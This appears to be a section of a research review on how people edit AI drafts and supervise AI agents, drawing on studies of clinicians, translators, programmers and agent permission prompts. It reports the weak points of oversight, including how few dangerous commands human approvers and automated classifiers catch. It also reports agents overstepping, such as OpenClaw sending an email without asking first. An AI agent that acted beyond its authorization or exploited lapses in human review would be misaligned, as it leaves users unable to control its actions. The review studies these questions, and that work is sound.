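People also like to control an AI's behavior while it works. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a cooking game with an AI partner. They mostly chose a partner whose behavior they could set over one with fixed or hidden settings, and judged it more predictable and effective. But all the options were AI partners, so the study didn't test whether this control would persuade someone who would rather cook alone to accept an AI partner.

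*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce algorithm aversion, but it doesn't settle how much editing matters. On average, the methods had an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. The promising examples the paper names are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective, neither of which involves editing.

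### Few tests with language models

All these forecasting experiments used statistical models or other people's predictions. A direct test with a language model would offer the model's work to two groups, allow only one group to edit it, and compare how many people in each group hand over the task. No such test seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, and the closest studies each lack part of this design.

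*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) comes close to answering this question for AI agents. In some conditions, users could rewrite, add, delete or split the steps in an agent's plan, while in others the plan went ahead as written. But everyone had to use the agent, so the experiment can't show whether the option to edit made people more willing to use it. Editing didn't necessarily bring users' trust closer to the agent's reliability, and it could make good plans worse.

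In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI drafts to match their own style. When asked how they would like to write in future when style matters, 58 preferred to edit AI drafts, 20 preferred to write without AI and 3 preferred to use AI drafts unedited. They were also more willing to use AI for such writing than before the study. Everyone could edit, so that increase may come from trying the AI rather than from being able to edit. The 58 to 3 split suggests that few of them would want drafts they couldn't change, but these are stated preferences about one kind of writing.

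### From forecasts to text, code and plans

A forecast is unusually easy to edit because a person can type a new number without affecting the other 19 forecasts. In a report or program, correcting one part can make another part wrong, and deleting a step from an agent's plan can leave a later step without the information it needs. The option to edit is less useful when editing takes a lot of work.

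A 2-percentile limit also has no obvious equivalent for text, where changing one word, such as "rose" to "fell", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The finding that small changes attract as many people as large ones therefore can't be applied directly to a paragraph or a program, where a small edit can have a large effect.

Dietvorst's participants also had to commit to the model before seeing its forecasts. The officer can ask a chat assistant for a draft, read it and discard it, losing little more than the time that took. Adding an edit button to such an assistant would probably increase use less than the option to edit did in the forecasting experiments, because users can already reject its output and edit most of the text and code it produces.

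The experiments apply more closely to agents that act before the user sees the result. If an agent will file the claim directly with the funder, the officer has to decide in advance whether to let it. Being able to change its plan or set some conditions could make her more willing to let it file, as similar control did for people choosing whether to use a forecasting model. This guess is reasonable because people in the survey of everyday uses also wanted AI to do much of the work while they kept important decisions. But people may want more than token control over an agent that could send a wrong claim to a funder, a risk they didn't face with the forecasting model.

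### When the option only reassures

An edit option merely reassures people if it makes them hand over more work without helping them correct the errors that matter. The 2-percentile limit on edits came close to this. It did no harm in the experiment because the model was better than most participants, so using it usually improved their results. With an assistant that does a task badly, the same reassurance would lead people to rely on it too much.

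People writing with an opinionated AI assistant in *Reactive Writers* (2026) also felt comfortable accepting its suggestions because they could revise or reject them. "If there was something that I didn't agree with, I wouldn't accept it," one said. But several acknowledged that accepting suggestions could move their writing in directions they hadn't intended. Participants in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) described the AI as a tool and said they edited its drafts to their own taste, but their texts stayed close to the AI's content.

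People may not edit much even when they can. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants were told to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they made far fewer and smaller edits than the researchers had expected. Some may have left a paragraph alone because it already matched their opinion, so a lack of edits doesn't prove that the option to edit falsely reassured them.

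*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found that a procedure for refining a language model's plans increased people's trust in the planner but did not significantly improve their judgment of whether its plans were correct. The researchers suggest this may be a sign of over-trust in some situations.

In the cost model, editing helps only with errors that the officer notices. Suppose the assistant gets 60% of claims right, and she expects to correct three-quarters of its errors. She hands the claims over because she expects each to take 43 minutes on average, compared with 60 if she does it herself. If she catches only a quarter of the errors, the average is 101 minutes. She could find out how many she misses by asking a colleague to recheck some of the claims she has edited.

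## What happens when people edit AI drafts

A colleague who rechecked the officer's claims could tell her which errors she had missed, but not why she missed them, because editing a draft takes several steps and she could have gone wrong at any of them.

### The steps of an edit

Suppose the assistant drafts the four-page report for the trustees, and the officer sets out to correct it.

A person who edits an AI draft has to read it first. This takes time that writing the report themselves would not have required, and it shows them the assistant's version before they have thought of their own. For example, if a draft report to trustees discusses heating, salaries and rent, the editor may correct every sentence and still send a report on the same three topics. This is a form of anchoring, with the draft taking the place of the editor's own first estimate.

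Next she has to notice what is wrong. She can check a false figure against the ledger, but if the draft doesn't mention that the boiler needs replacing next year, no sentence in it looks wrong. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot for this reason.

She then decides whether to repair the text or start again. She can waste time by patching a paragraph built on the wrong cause, or by throwing away a good table because of one wrong figure. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) analyzed 53,600 edits that more than 1,000 programmers made to AI-suggested code. When a programmer's first edit was a small adjustment, such as renaming a variable, the next edit removed the suggestion 23% of the time.

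Someone who changes the heating total in an AI-drafted report may also need to update other parts, such as a percentage based on the old total. She could ask the assistant to correct them all, but it may also rewrite paragraphs she has already checked. When Liang and colleagues had leading models complete a programmer's edit, the models tended to change too much and often reversed what the programmer had just done. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), language models changed 87% to 99% of the segments in human drafts, while human editors changed 52%.

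Finally, she should read the whole report again, because she has changed only what she noticed. She has changed so much of it that it may feel more thoroughly checked than it is.

### Doctors' replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The article describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors review and edit 18 AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

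- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, treated as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of about two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed a child's condition. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts.

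Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and at least four others must have edited it but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI, and 75% believed its drafts were safe to use.

All the doctors worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the same danger signs if they had written the replies themselves. They may also have taken less care because the patients were fictitious.

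Field studies have mostly measured time rather than errors. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 52 volunteers at a Californian health system to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 doctors who received none. With drafts, doctors spent 22% longer reading before they began a reply. Their replies were 18% longer, but the time they spent replying did not change significantly.

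The longer replies suggest that doctors anchor on the AI's drafts, as does one of the paper's examples. The AI drafted an offer to prescribe a higher dose. The doctor instead raised concerns about the dose and asked what the patient thought, but kept the draft's pleasantries and covered the same topics in the same order. Anchoring isn't inevitable, though. Another doctor kept only the first sentence of a draft and cut the message from 103 words to 59.

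*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examines 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital, who could start each reply from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. The clinicians chose the draft 58% of the time, but in more than half of those cases they kept less than a tenth of it. The times in the table are medians, so they don't add up across a row.

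| How the reply began | Reading before starting | Writing | Total | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s | 34 |
| Draft, at least a tenth kept | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s | 54 |
| Draft, less than a tenth kept | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s | 37 |

Clinicians who kept the draft wrote faster, but reading it took up the time they saved. The differences in total time may be due to chance. Clinicians also chose how to start each reply, so the replies in the last row may have been harder to write.

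Doctors elsewhere used drafts less often. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers in New York used 19.4% of them. The time to answer a message fell by about 7%, but the system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to review. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Californian pilot in which clinicians used 20% of the drafts and saved no time, yet reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. Editing a draft may therefore feel easier than writing a reply, even when it takes as long.

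Models newer than GPT-4 may write drafts that need less work, but a model can't include information it doesn't have. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts by three small models with replies that expert clinicians had written without time pressure. The drafts contained about a quarter of the experts' content, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched anything in the experts' replies. These figures overstate how much a doctor would change, since two good replies can differ. The models were particularly poor at asking patients for more information, and an editor can easily overlook a missing question.

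### Notes from medical visits

AI also drafts notes from recordings of medical visits, and editing these drafts more often saves time. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, doctors took 81 seconds to write notes on 68 orthopedic patients and 55 seconds to edit them from an AI draft. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies that counted editing time, also found an overall saving, though there were signs that less favorable results had gone unpublished. But in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 164 emergency clinicians spent about as long editing notes they wrote with AI as notes they wrote without it.

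Much of the editing involves adding what the draft left out. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 AI notes and deleted only 2,274. They evidently noticed many omissions, but the word counts don't measure how many they missed.

The amount of editing is a poor measure of how well someone has checked an AI-drafted clinical note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched. One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%. Wang and Wang (2026) report in *Beyond accuracy and time saved* that reviewers of 356 notes found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. They point out that a low edit rate can mean that the drafts are good or that the review is superficial.

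Careful review can work, however. *For the record* cites research in which it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The doctors in the simulation did far worse, perhaps because an editor can check a transcript against what someone said, but has to think of a missed diagnosis to notice that it is missing.

### Translations

Translators were correcting machine translations, which they call post-editing, long before chat assistants existed. In *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, Terribile (2023) compared post-editing with translating from scratch, using a translation company's records of 90 million words of work by 879 translators over two and a half years.

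Post-editing was 66% faster on average, so it took about 40% less time per word. The change in speed ranged from a 130% gain for English to French to a 7% loss for English to Swedish. For English to Polish, post-editing was 18% faster on average but 4% slower in 89% of the jobs. Large gains on a few jobs must have raised that average, so a translator who relied on it would have wrongly expected to save time on most jobs.

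These were real jobs rather than an experiment, so differences between texts and translators may explain some of the results. The number of characters translators changed did not reliably predict how long they took. This may be because much of their work is deciding whether a sentence needs changing, which takes time even when they leave it alone.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements, in machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch to test how thoroughly professionals check. Twenty-four translators edited the texts, most of them with highlights on words that might be wrong. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors than those without, so those without highlights must have left some serious errors in.

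Other translators then graded a sample of the edited translations and found that editing had brought most passages close to the highest possible score, including many that had started out poor. Better drafts don't reliably make editing faster, and even a good translation has to be read against the original. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* reports that a 2021 study found a much more complicated relationship between draft quality and editing speed than earlier research had suggested.

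### Code

Programmers keep or delete most AI code instead of repairing it by hand. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from programmers who had agreed to share them. Of the code the agents produced, 59% ended up in a commit, a saved set of changes to a project. People deleted another 30%, and the agents rewrote about 8%, usually after the user objected. People overwrote the remaining 3% or so themselves.

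Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern with shorter suggestions. Programmers abandoned 31% of suggestions within 15 minutes of accepting them, and tended to leave the rest largely intact. Liang and colleagues also cite a study of about 1,000 Google developers, who edited the code 62% of the time after accepting an AI's change. The findings are compatible if programmers edit often but seldom make large changes.

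Baumann and colleagues also compared sessions by who wrote the committed code:

| Who wrote the code | Median time per 100 lines | Median AI cost per 100 lines | Agent's code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 7.6 minutes | $1.33 | – |
| Person and agent | 5.5 minutes | $0.92 | 56% |
| Agent (over 99%) | 10.7 minutes | $2.71 | 65% |

Work was quickest when people shared the writing with the agent, and slowest when they left nearly all of it to the agent. But the difference may partly reflect which kinds of work people choose to share, and the measured times don't fully count the time users spent themselves.

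Users kept more of the code when the agent wrote nearly all of it, but an automated scan found that this code introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as code they wrote with the agent. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that users may have kept more of it because they looked at it less closely.

Once code is part of a project, it isn't clear whether AI code needs more correction than human code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed about 649,000 lines in 215 open-source projects and found that agents' code was not modified sooner than human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that such results depend on how researchers measure survival and which projects they study. In one project, 17% of the lines written with supervised AI were later modified, compared with 93% of the human lines.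 In another, the figures were 73% and 1%, although the 73% came from only 30 lines. People made almost nine in ten of the later commits that modified agents' code, so agents' users may be leaving some of the editing to the project's maintainers.

### When editing takes longer than writing

An AI draft saves a person time if she keeps it, but wastes time if she reads it, tries to repair it and then writes her own version. If she saves S minutes on each draft she keeps and wastes W minutes on each one she discards, starting from drafts saves time overall only if the share she keeps is greater than W/(S + W).

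In the Dutch hospital, a kept draft saved 4 seconds compared with a blank page, and a discarded one added 14 seconds. Clinicians would have had to keep 78% of the drafts they started from to break even, but they kept 43%. At that rate, starting from a draft took about 6 seconds longer on average than starting from a blank page. This is a rough estimate because it treats medians as averages and small differences as real. If a kept draft saved 26 seconds, as in the orthopedic notes, keeping 35% would be enough to break even.

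Writing from scratch is therefore most likely to be quicker when the text is short and the writer already knows what to say. The officer can probably write "Thank you, the claim arrived today" faster than she can read a draft. She may also do better alone when the draft lacks facts that only she has, or when she must check every sentence against the ledger. People with less to add to a draft may gain more from using one. Wang and Wang describe a messaging pilot in which support staff saved 23 seconds per reply and clinicians saved 3.

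Missed errors can outweigh such savings. Saving four seconds per message adds up to 67 minutes over a thousand messages, so one more missed error that takes longer than that to fix would cancel the gain. In the cost model, too, catching more errors saved far more time than fixing them faster.

Someone editing an AI draft can waste less effort by deciding early whether to keep it. If the first paragraph rests on a wrong assumption, they should probably discard the draft or ask for a new one before correcting sentences.

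### Whose work it is

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes psychological ownership as the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. People who edit AI drafts seem to feel less of it than people who write for themselves, but how much they feel depends on how they work with the AI. According to research reviewed in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people feel more ownership when the AI edits their text than when it writes for them. They also feel more when they work its suggestions in by hand instead of having them inserted automatically, and when they write longer prompts.

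People can claim authorship of a text without feeling that it is theirs. In an experiment with postcards, people felt little ownership of messages that an AI had written, but did not name the AI as the author. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study in which people felt more ownership of technical content, such as emails, than of creative content, such as poems. Participants in that study were also sometimes willing to claim authorship of work that didn't feel like theirs.

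Ownership might improve checking, because people who feel responsible for a text have a reason to get it right. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites research by Wasi and colleagues in which people felt more in control and more accountable when they actively edited or selected the AI's suggestions. But ownership could also weaken checking. Dietvorst's participants overrated their own forecasts. Similarly, an officer who reworks a paragraph until it sounds like her may come to trust it as she trusts her own writing, even if it still contains an invented cause that she didn't notice.

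These studies mostly measured feelings rather than errors caught, so they don't settle the question. Formal responsibility alone is clearly not enough to make people catch errors. Doctors are responsible for what they send to patients, yet most of those in the simulation missed any given error. In the Californian trial, the system by default added a line to each reply stating that the named doctor had reviewed and edited it. Patients can learn from such a line who is responsible, but not how carefully that doctor read the draft.

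A second reader doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Terribile found that revisers, who check a translator's finished work, checked post-edited texts 38% faster than they checked human translations. Terribile suggests that some may have regarded post-editing as inferior work and checked it less thoroughly, but could not test this with the company's records. Researchers could test whether ownership affects checking by planting errors in drafts, varying how much people contribute to the text, and counting the errors that remain.

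### What makes a draft easy to edit

**Visible changes** let editors see what the assistant has altered since they last checked the text. Language models tend to rewrite too much, which is a good reason to want this feature but doesn't show how many errors it would catch. The closest evidence comes from the translators' highlights, which marked possible errors rather than changes. Translators corrected more of the planted errors with the highlights, but did not become consistently faster. Several found the highlights distracting, and most did not think the highlights had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Highlights can also draw attention away from unmarked errors, so some translators ignored them and checked every sentence.

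Dividing a draft into small units lets people accept one part and reject another. *AnchoredAI* found that attaching an AI's comments to specific passages increased writers' sense of control and ownership. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians often used AI only for the sections of a note where they considered it reliable. Health workers studied in New York preferred concise drafts that were rich in information. These findings don't show that people catch more errors in small units, and checking one paragraph at a time could make it harder to notice contradictions between paragraphs.

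Fok and Weld argue that explanations help by letting people verify an answer. If they're right, sources should improve checking. The review of speech-recognition notes fits this argument but doesn't test it. Even if a source supports a sentence, it may not show that the draft left out something more important.

Undo lets people try a draft and easily return to the earlier version. Programmers clearly use this option, since 21% of their first edits to an accepted suggestion removed it. This is evidence that they want undo, but not that it improves their code. Undo also helps only until the work takes effect, which is presumably why the Dutch hospital required clinicians to open a draft as a reply before sending it.

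These features do little to reveal omissions. Before opening the draft, the officer could list the five things the trustees most need to know, then check whether the draft includes each one. The list would probably include the boiler, and it would give her something besides the draft to start from. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI drafts.

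## Approving, interrupting and correcting agents

The officer can take as long as she likes over a draft, because nothing happens until she sends it. But if she asks an agent to prepare and file the charity's monthly claim, it may read the ledger, fill in the form and submit it on the funder's website within minutes, without waiting for her to check it. To control what it does, she has to step in before or during the work, or undo it afterwards.

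| When | What she can do | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Change its plan | To spot a mistake in steps that haven't happened yet |
| Before each action | Approve or refuse it | To understand what the action will do |
| While it works | Interrupt and redirect it | To be watching at the right moment |
| Afterwards | Undo what it did | To notice in time, and to have something to restore |

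### Why some actions can't be edited

People can edit only what they still control. Once the claim reaches the funder, the officer can no longer edit the copy that matters. She can send a correction, but the funder has still received the first claim and may have paid it. Similarly, if the agent deletes the ledger and there is no backup, she has nothing to edit.

In the model, a user who catches an error before filing saves 290 minutes. Catching it after filing saves her little or no time, because she still has to write to the funder and refile.

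Irreversible actions seem to be rare. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, a job of 100 actions would include just under one irreversible action on average. But almost half of the actions came from software engineering, and an agent that files claims and writes to trustees may take irreversible actions more often.

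### Changing the plan

Correcting a plan is cheap, but it helps only if people can tell good plans from bad ones.

*Plan-Then-Execute* tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Three plans were sound and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each step as the agent worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

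The 127 people who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones as often as the sound ones, about 87% of the time. Some of this trust was reasonable, since the flawed plan for paying a credit card bill still led to the right result about three-quarters of the time. But between 80% and 89% of them also trusted the plan for two currency exchanges, which never worked for them. That plan put both exchanges in one step, and the agent left one out because it could take only one action per step.

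The table shows how often each group got the right result.

| Task | No control | Could correct steps | Could edit the plan | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

A tutorial had explained how to split a step in two, but few people did so successfully for the currency plan. Others edited the alarm plan, which was already sound, and made it worse. The trip plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its steps sometimes noticed, but more than three-quarters of them still ended up with the wrong result. The differences in the overall averages may be due to chance.

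The design made correction harder than necessary because people could not return to the plan once execution began. Someone who noticed the missing exchange then could not add a step for it.

Users of Claude Code seem to pay attention to plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. These rates don't show that users reject the right plans. Some may reject a sound plan because reading it made them realize they wanted something else, which is a good use of a plan but doesn't catch errors.

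### Approving each action

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests. They may still be reviewing them carefully, since a perfectly careful user would approve 97% if that share of the requests were safe.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure how many dangerous requests people catch. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. An automated classifier that looks for risky actions judged the same commands. The table is based on Anthropic's counts.

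| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Together, they would have stopped only six more commands than the automated check alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. But the decline fits older research showing that people notice security warnings less the more often they see them.

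Anthropic makes the product and used these results to justify changing it, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which gave them less reason to be careful than a developer at work, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what share of dangerous commands developers catch in their own projects, but it shows that a prompt can fail to make people look.

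*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share was nearly as high (61%) among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Knowing about the risks therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people review actions closely.

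Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People may overrate their own care, but these answers suggest that they at least try to focus their attention on riskier actions.

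They don't read everything partly because there are so many requests. An interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. The requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show a command instead of its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Of the 290 reports the paper analyzed, 31 involved uninformative prompts as a contributing factor, and 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval.

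A person who reads each permission prompt carefully can still miss an error in the work itself. An agent may need permission to open the ledger, fill in the form and save it. Each of these actions is harmless, but the agent can still enter the March grant under the wrong year.

### Rules set in advance and automated approval

Users can reduce the number of prompts by setting rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action individually, and others relied on an automated review. The rest chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing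 information, deleting something and reading private information.

The people who set rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. But they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the people who judged every action, and about 15 points less than the automated review. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The three designs differed in several ways, so it isn't clear why people with rules approved more.

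Even so, people with rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, and those who judged every action blocked about 60%, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Yan's prompts described everyday actions such as purchases and emails, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many routine ones. People may therefore judge requests fairly well when the requests are readable and problems are common, though the studies differ too much to establish this.

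Anthropic responded to its results by removing most of the prompts. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans used the automated check by default. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. After a block, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would get the same default on these plans. Companies on its Enterprise plan had to opt in at first.

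Anthropic says the check does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a live service runs on. In Anthropic's test, the check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Without an automated check, these users' commands would often have run unreviewed.

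### Interrupting the agent

Before this change, Claude Code asked for approval unless users chose to let it run freely. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while those with about 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

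Anthropic interprets the figures as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This shift could reflect calibrated trust, if people supervise less closely on work the agent does well and interrupt when it goes wrong, but the same figures could also have other explanations.

A user who approves each action can object by refusing one. Once she turns on automatic approval, she has to interrupt instead, so interruptions would rise even if she objected no more often. She may also change the setting only once and keep it for every later session. Anthropic acknowledges that the default setting may explain some of the shift, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

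Experienced users may also have been more willing from the start to let the agent run. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions was a keen user who had averaged about five a day. Some of the change may also be habit, since people who have clicked "yes" hundreds of times may turn off the prompts because they no longer read them.

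The best evidence for calibrated trust is that Anthropic's own staff intervened less as Claude Code improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and averages can't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. The study shows that experienced users supervise agents differently, but it doesn't show that they supervise them better. Since August, the share of sessions with automatic approval has been an even poorer measure of trust, because most users get it without choosing it.

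The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to give it missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. People thus seem to interrupt mostly to clarify what they want, which they have more information about than the agent. These figures cover only the problems that people noticed.

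To interrupt an agent, people also have to keep watching it, which uses up some of the time they hoped to save. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people tried existing agents. Six said they could take control but were still unsure when to look. One said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

An agent can instead pause for review at chosen points. Suppose the officer's agent prepares the trustees' report in 30 one-minute steps and picks the wrong comparison year in step 3. If she checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 28 steps. If she also spends a minute checking after steps 10 and 20, she can catch the error at the first stop, and the agent has to redo only eight. The two extra checks take 2 minutes and save 20 when there is such an error, so they save time on average if it happens in more than one report in ten and she always notices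 it.

Zhou and colleagues used a more general version of this calculation to decide when an agent should pause. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these pauses than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the pauses. The experiment didn't compare them with approving every step or interrupting at will.

### Working alongside an agent

Some software lets people do a task themselves or give it to an agent in the same window, so they can take over without describing what they want. *Delegating or Doing?* compared students who could use both a website's menus and its AI assistant with students who had only the menus.

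| | Clicks per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| Menus only | 10.0 | 48.2 |
| Menus and assistant | 8.1 | 51.9 |
| Menus and assistant, told to prefer the assistant | 5.7 | 46.6 |

The assistant saved clicks, but the differences in time may be due to chance. After the assistant made a change, the site usually opened the affected page so that the student could see the result. This simple step might help people notice mistakes while they can still undo them, but the experiment didn't test whether it did.

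The students used the assistant as readily for deletions as for safer tasks, so the researchers conclude that designers shouldn't rely on users to avoid delegating risky ones. They recommend previews, confirmation steps and reversible operations for everything the agent does.

The autonomy developers give agents also varies more between developers than between activities. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, differences between developers accounted for about 28% of this variation, and differences between activities for only 2%. In more than half of their answers about what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, developers asked for agents with clear limits, visible actions or reversible actions.

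### Regret after delegating

People can regret that an agent acted without their authorization even if they have no complaint about its work. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this delegation regret in *Assistant or Actor?*. They had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use files, send messages and run commands on a person's computer. The students then rated each task on five-point scales.

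| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 objected, including one who had told it to send the email once it was written. The researchers considered the assignment check a higher-stakes task, but in that task the agent only said which file was the final version, and the student could check that before submitting anything. High stakes alone therefore don't explain why students wanted the agent to ask first.

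Students also rated the email as the least successful task, so their lower trust may partly reflect the poorer result. Sending it was both irreversible and visible to someone else, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the email went only to a test account.

These students wanted approval prompts. Of the 20, 15 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. Claude Code's users approve nearly all the prompts they get, but a request to send an email can show the user the email itself, as a draft she can edit before agreeing.

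### Which controls people use well

No experiment seems to have compared all these controls on the same task, so any ranking is tentative. Approving a long series of commands looks like the worst use of people's attention. People do better at telling an agent what they want, and probably at judging a result that it shows them at a sensible moment. Plans help settle what the user wants, but people can easily overlook a plausible mistake in one. Undo is valuable wherever it works, so it makes sense to give agents more freedom with backed-up files than with messages to other people.

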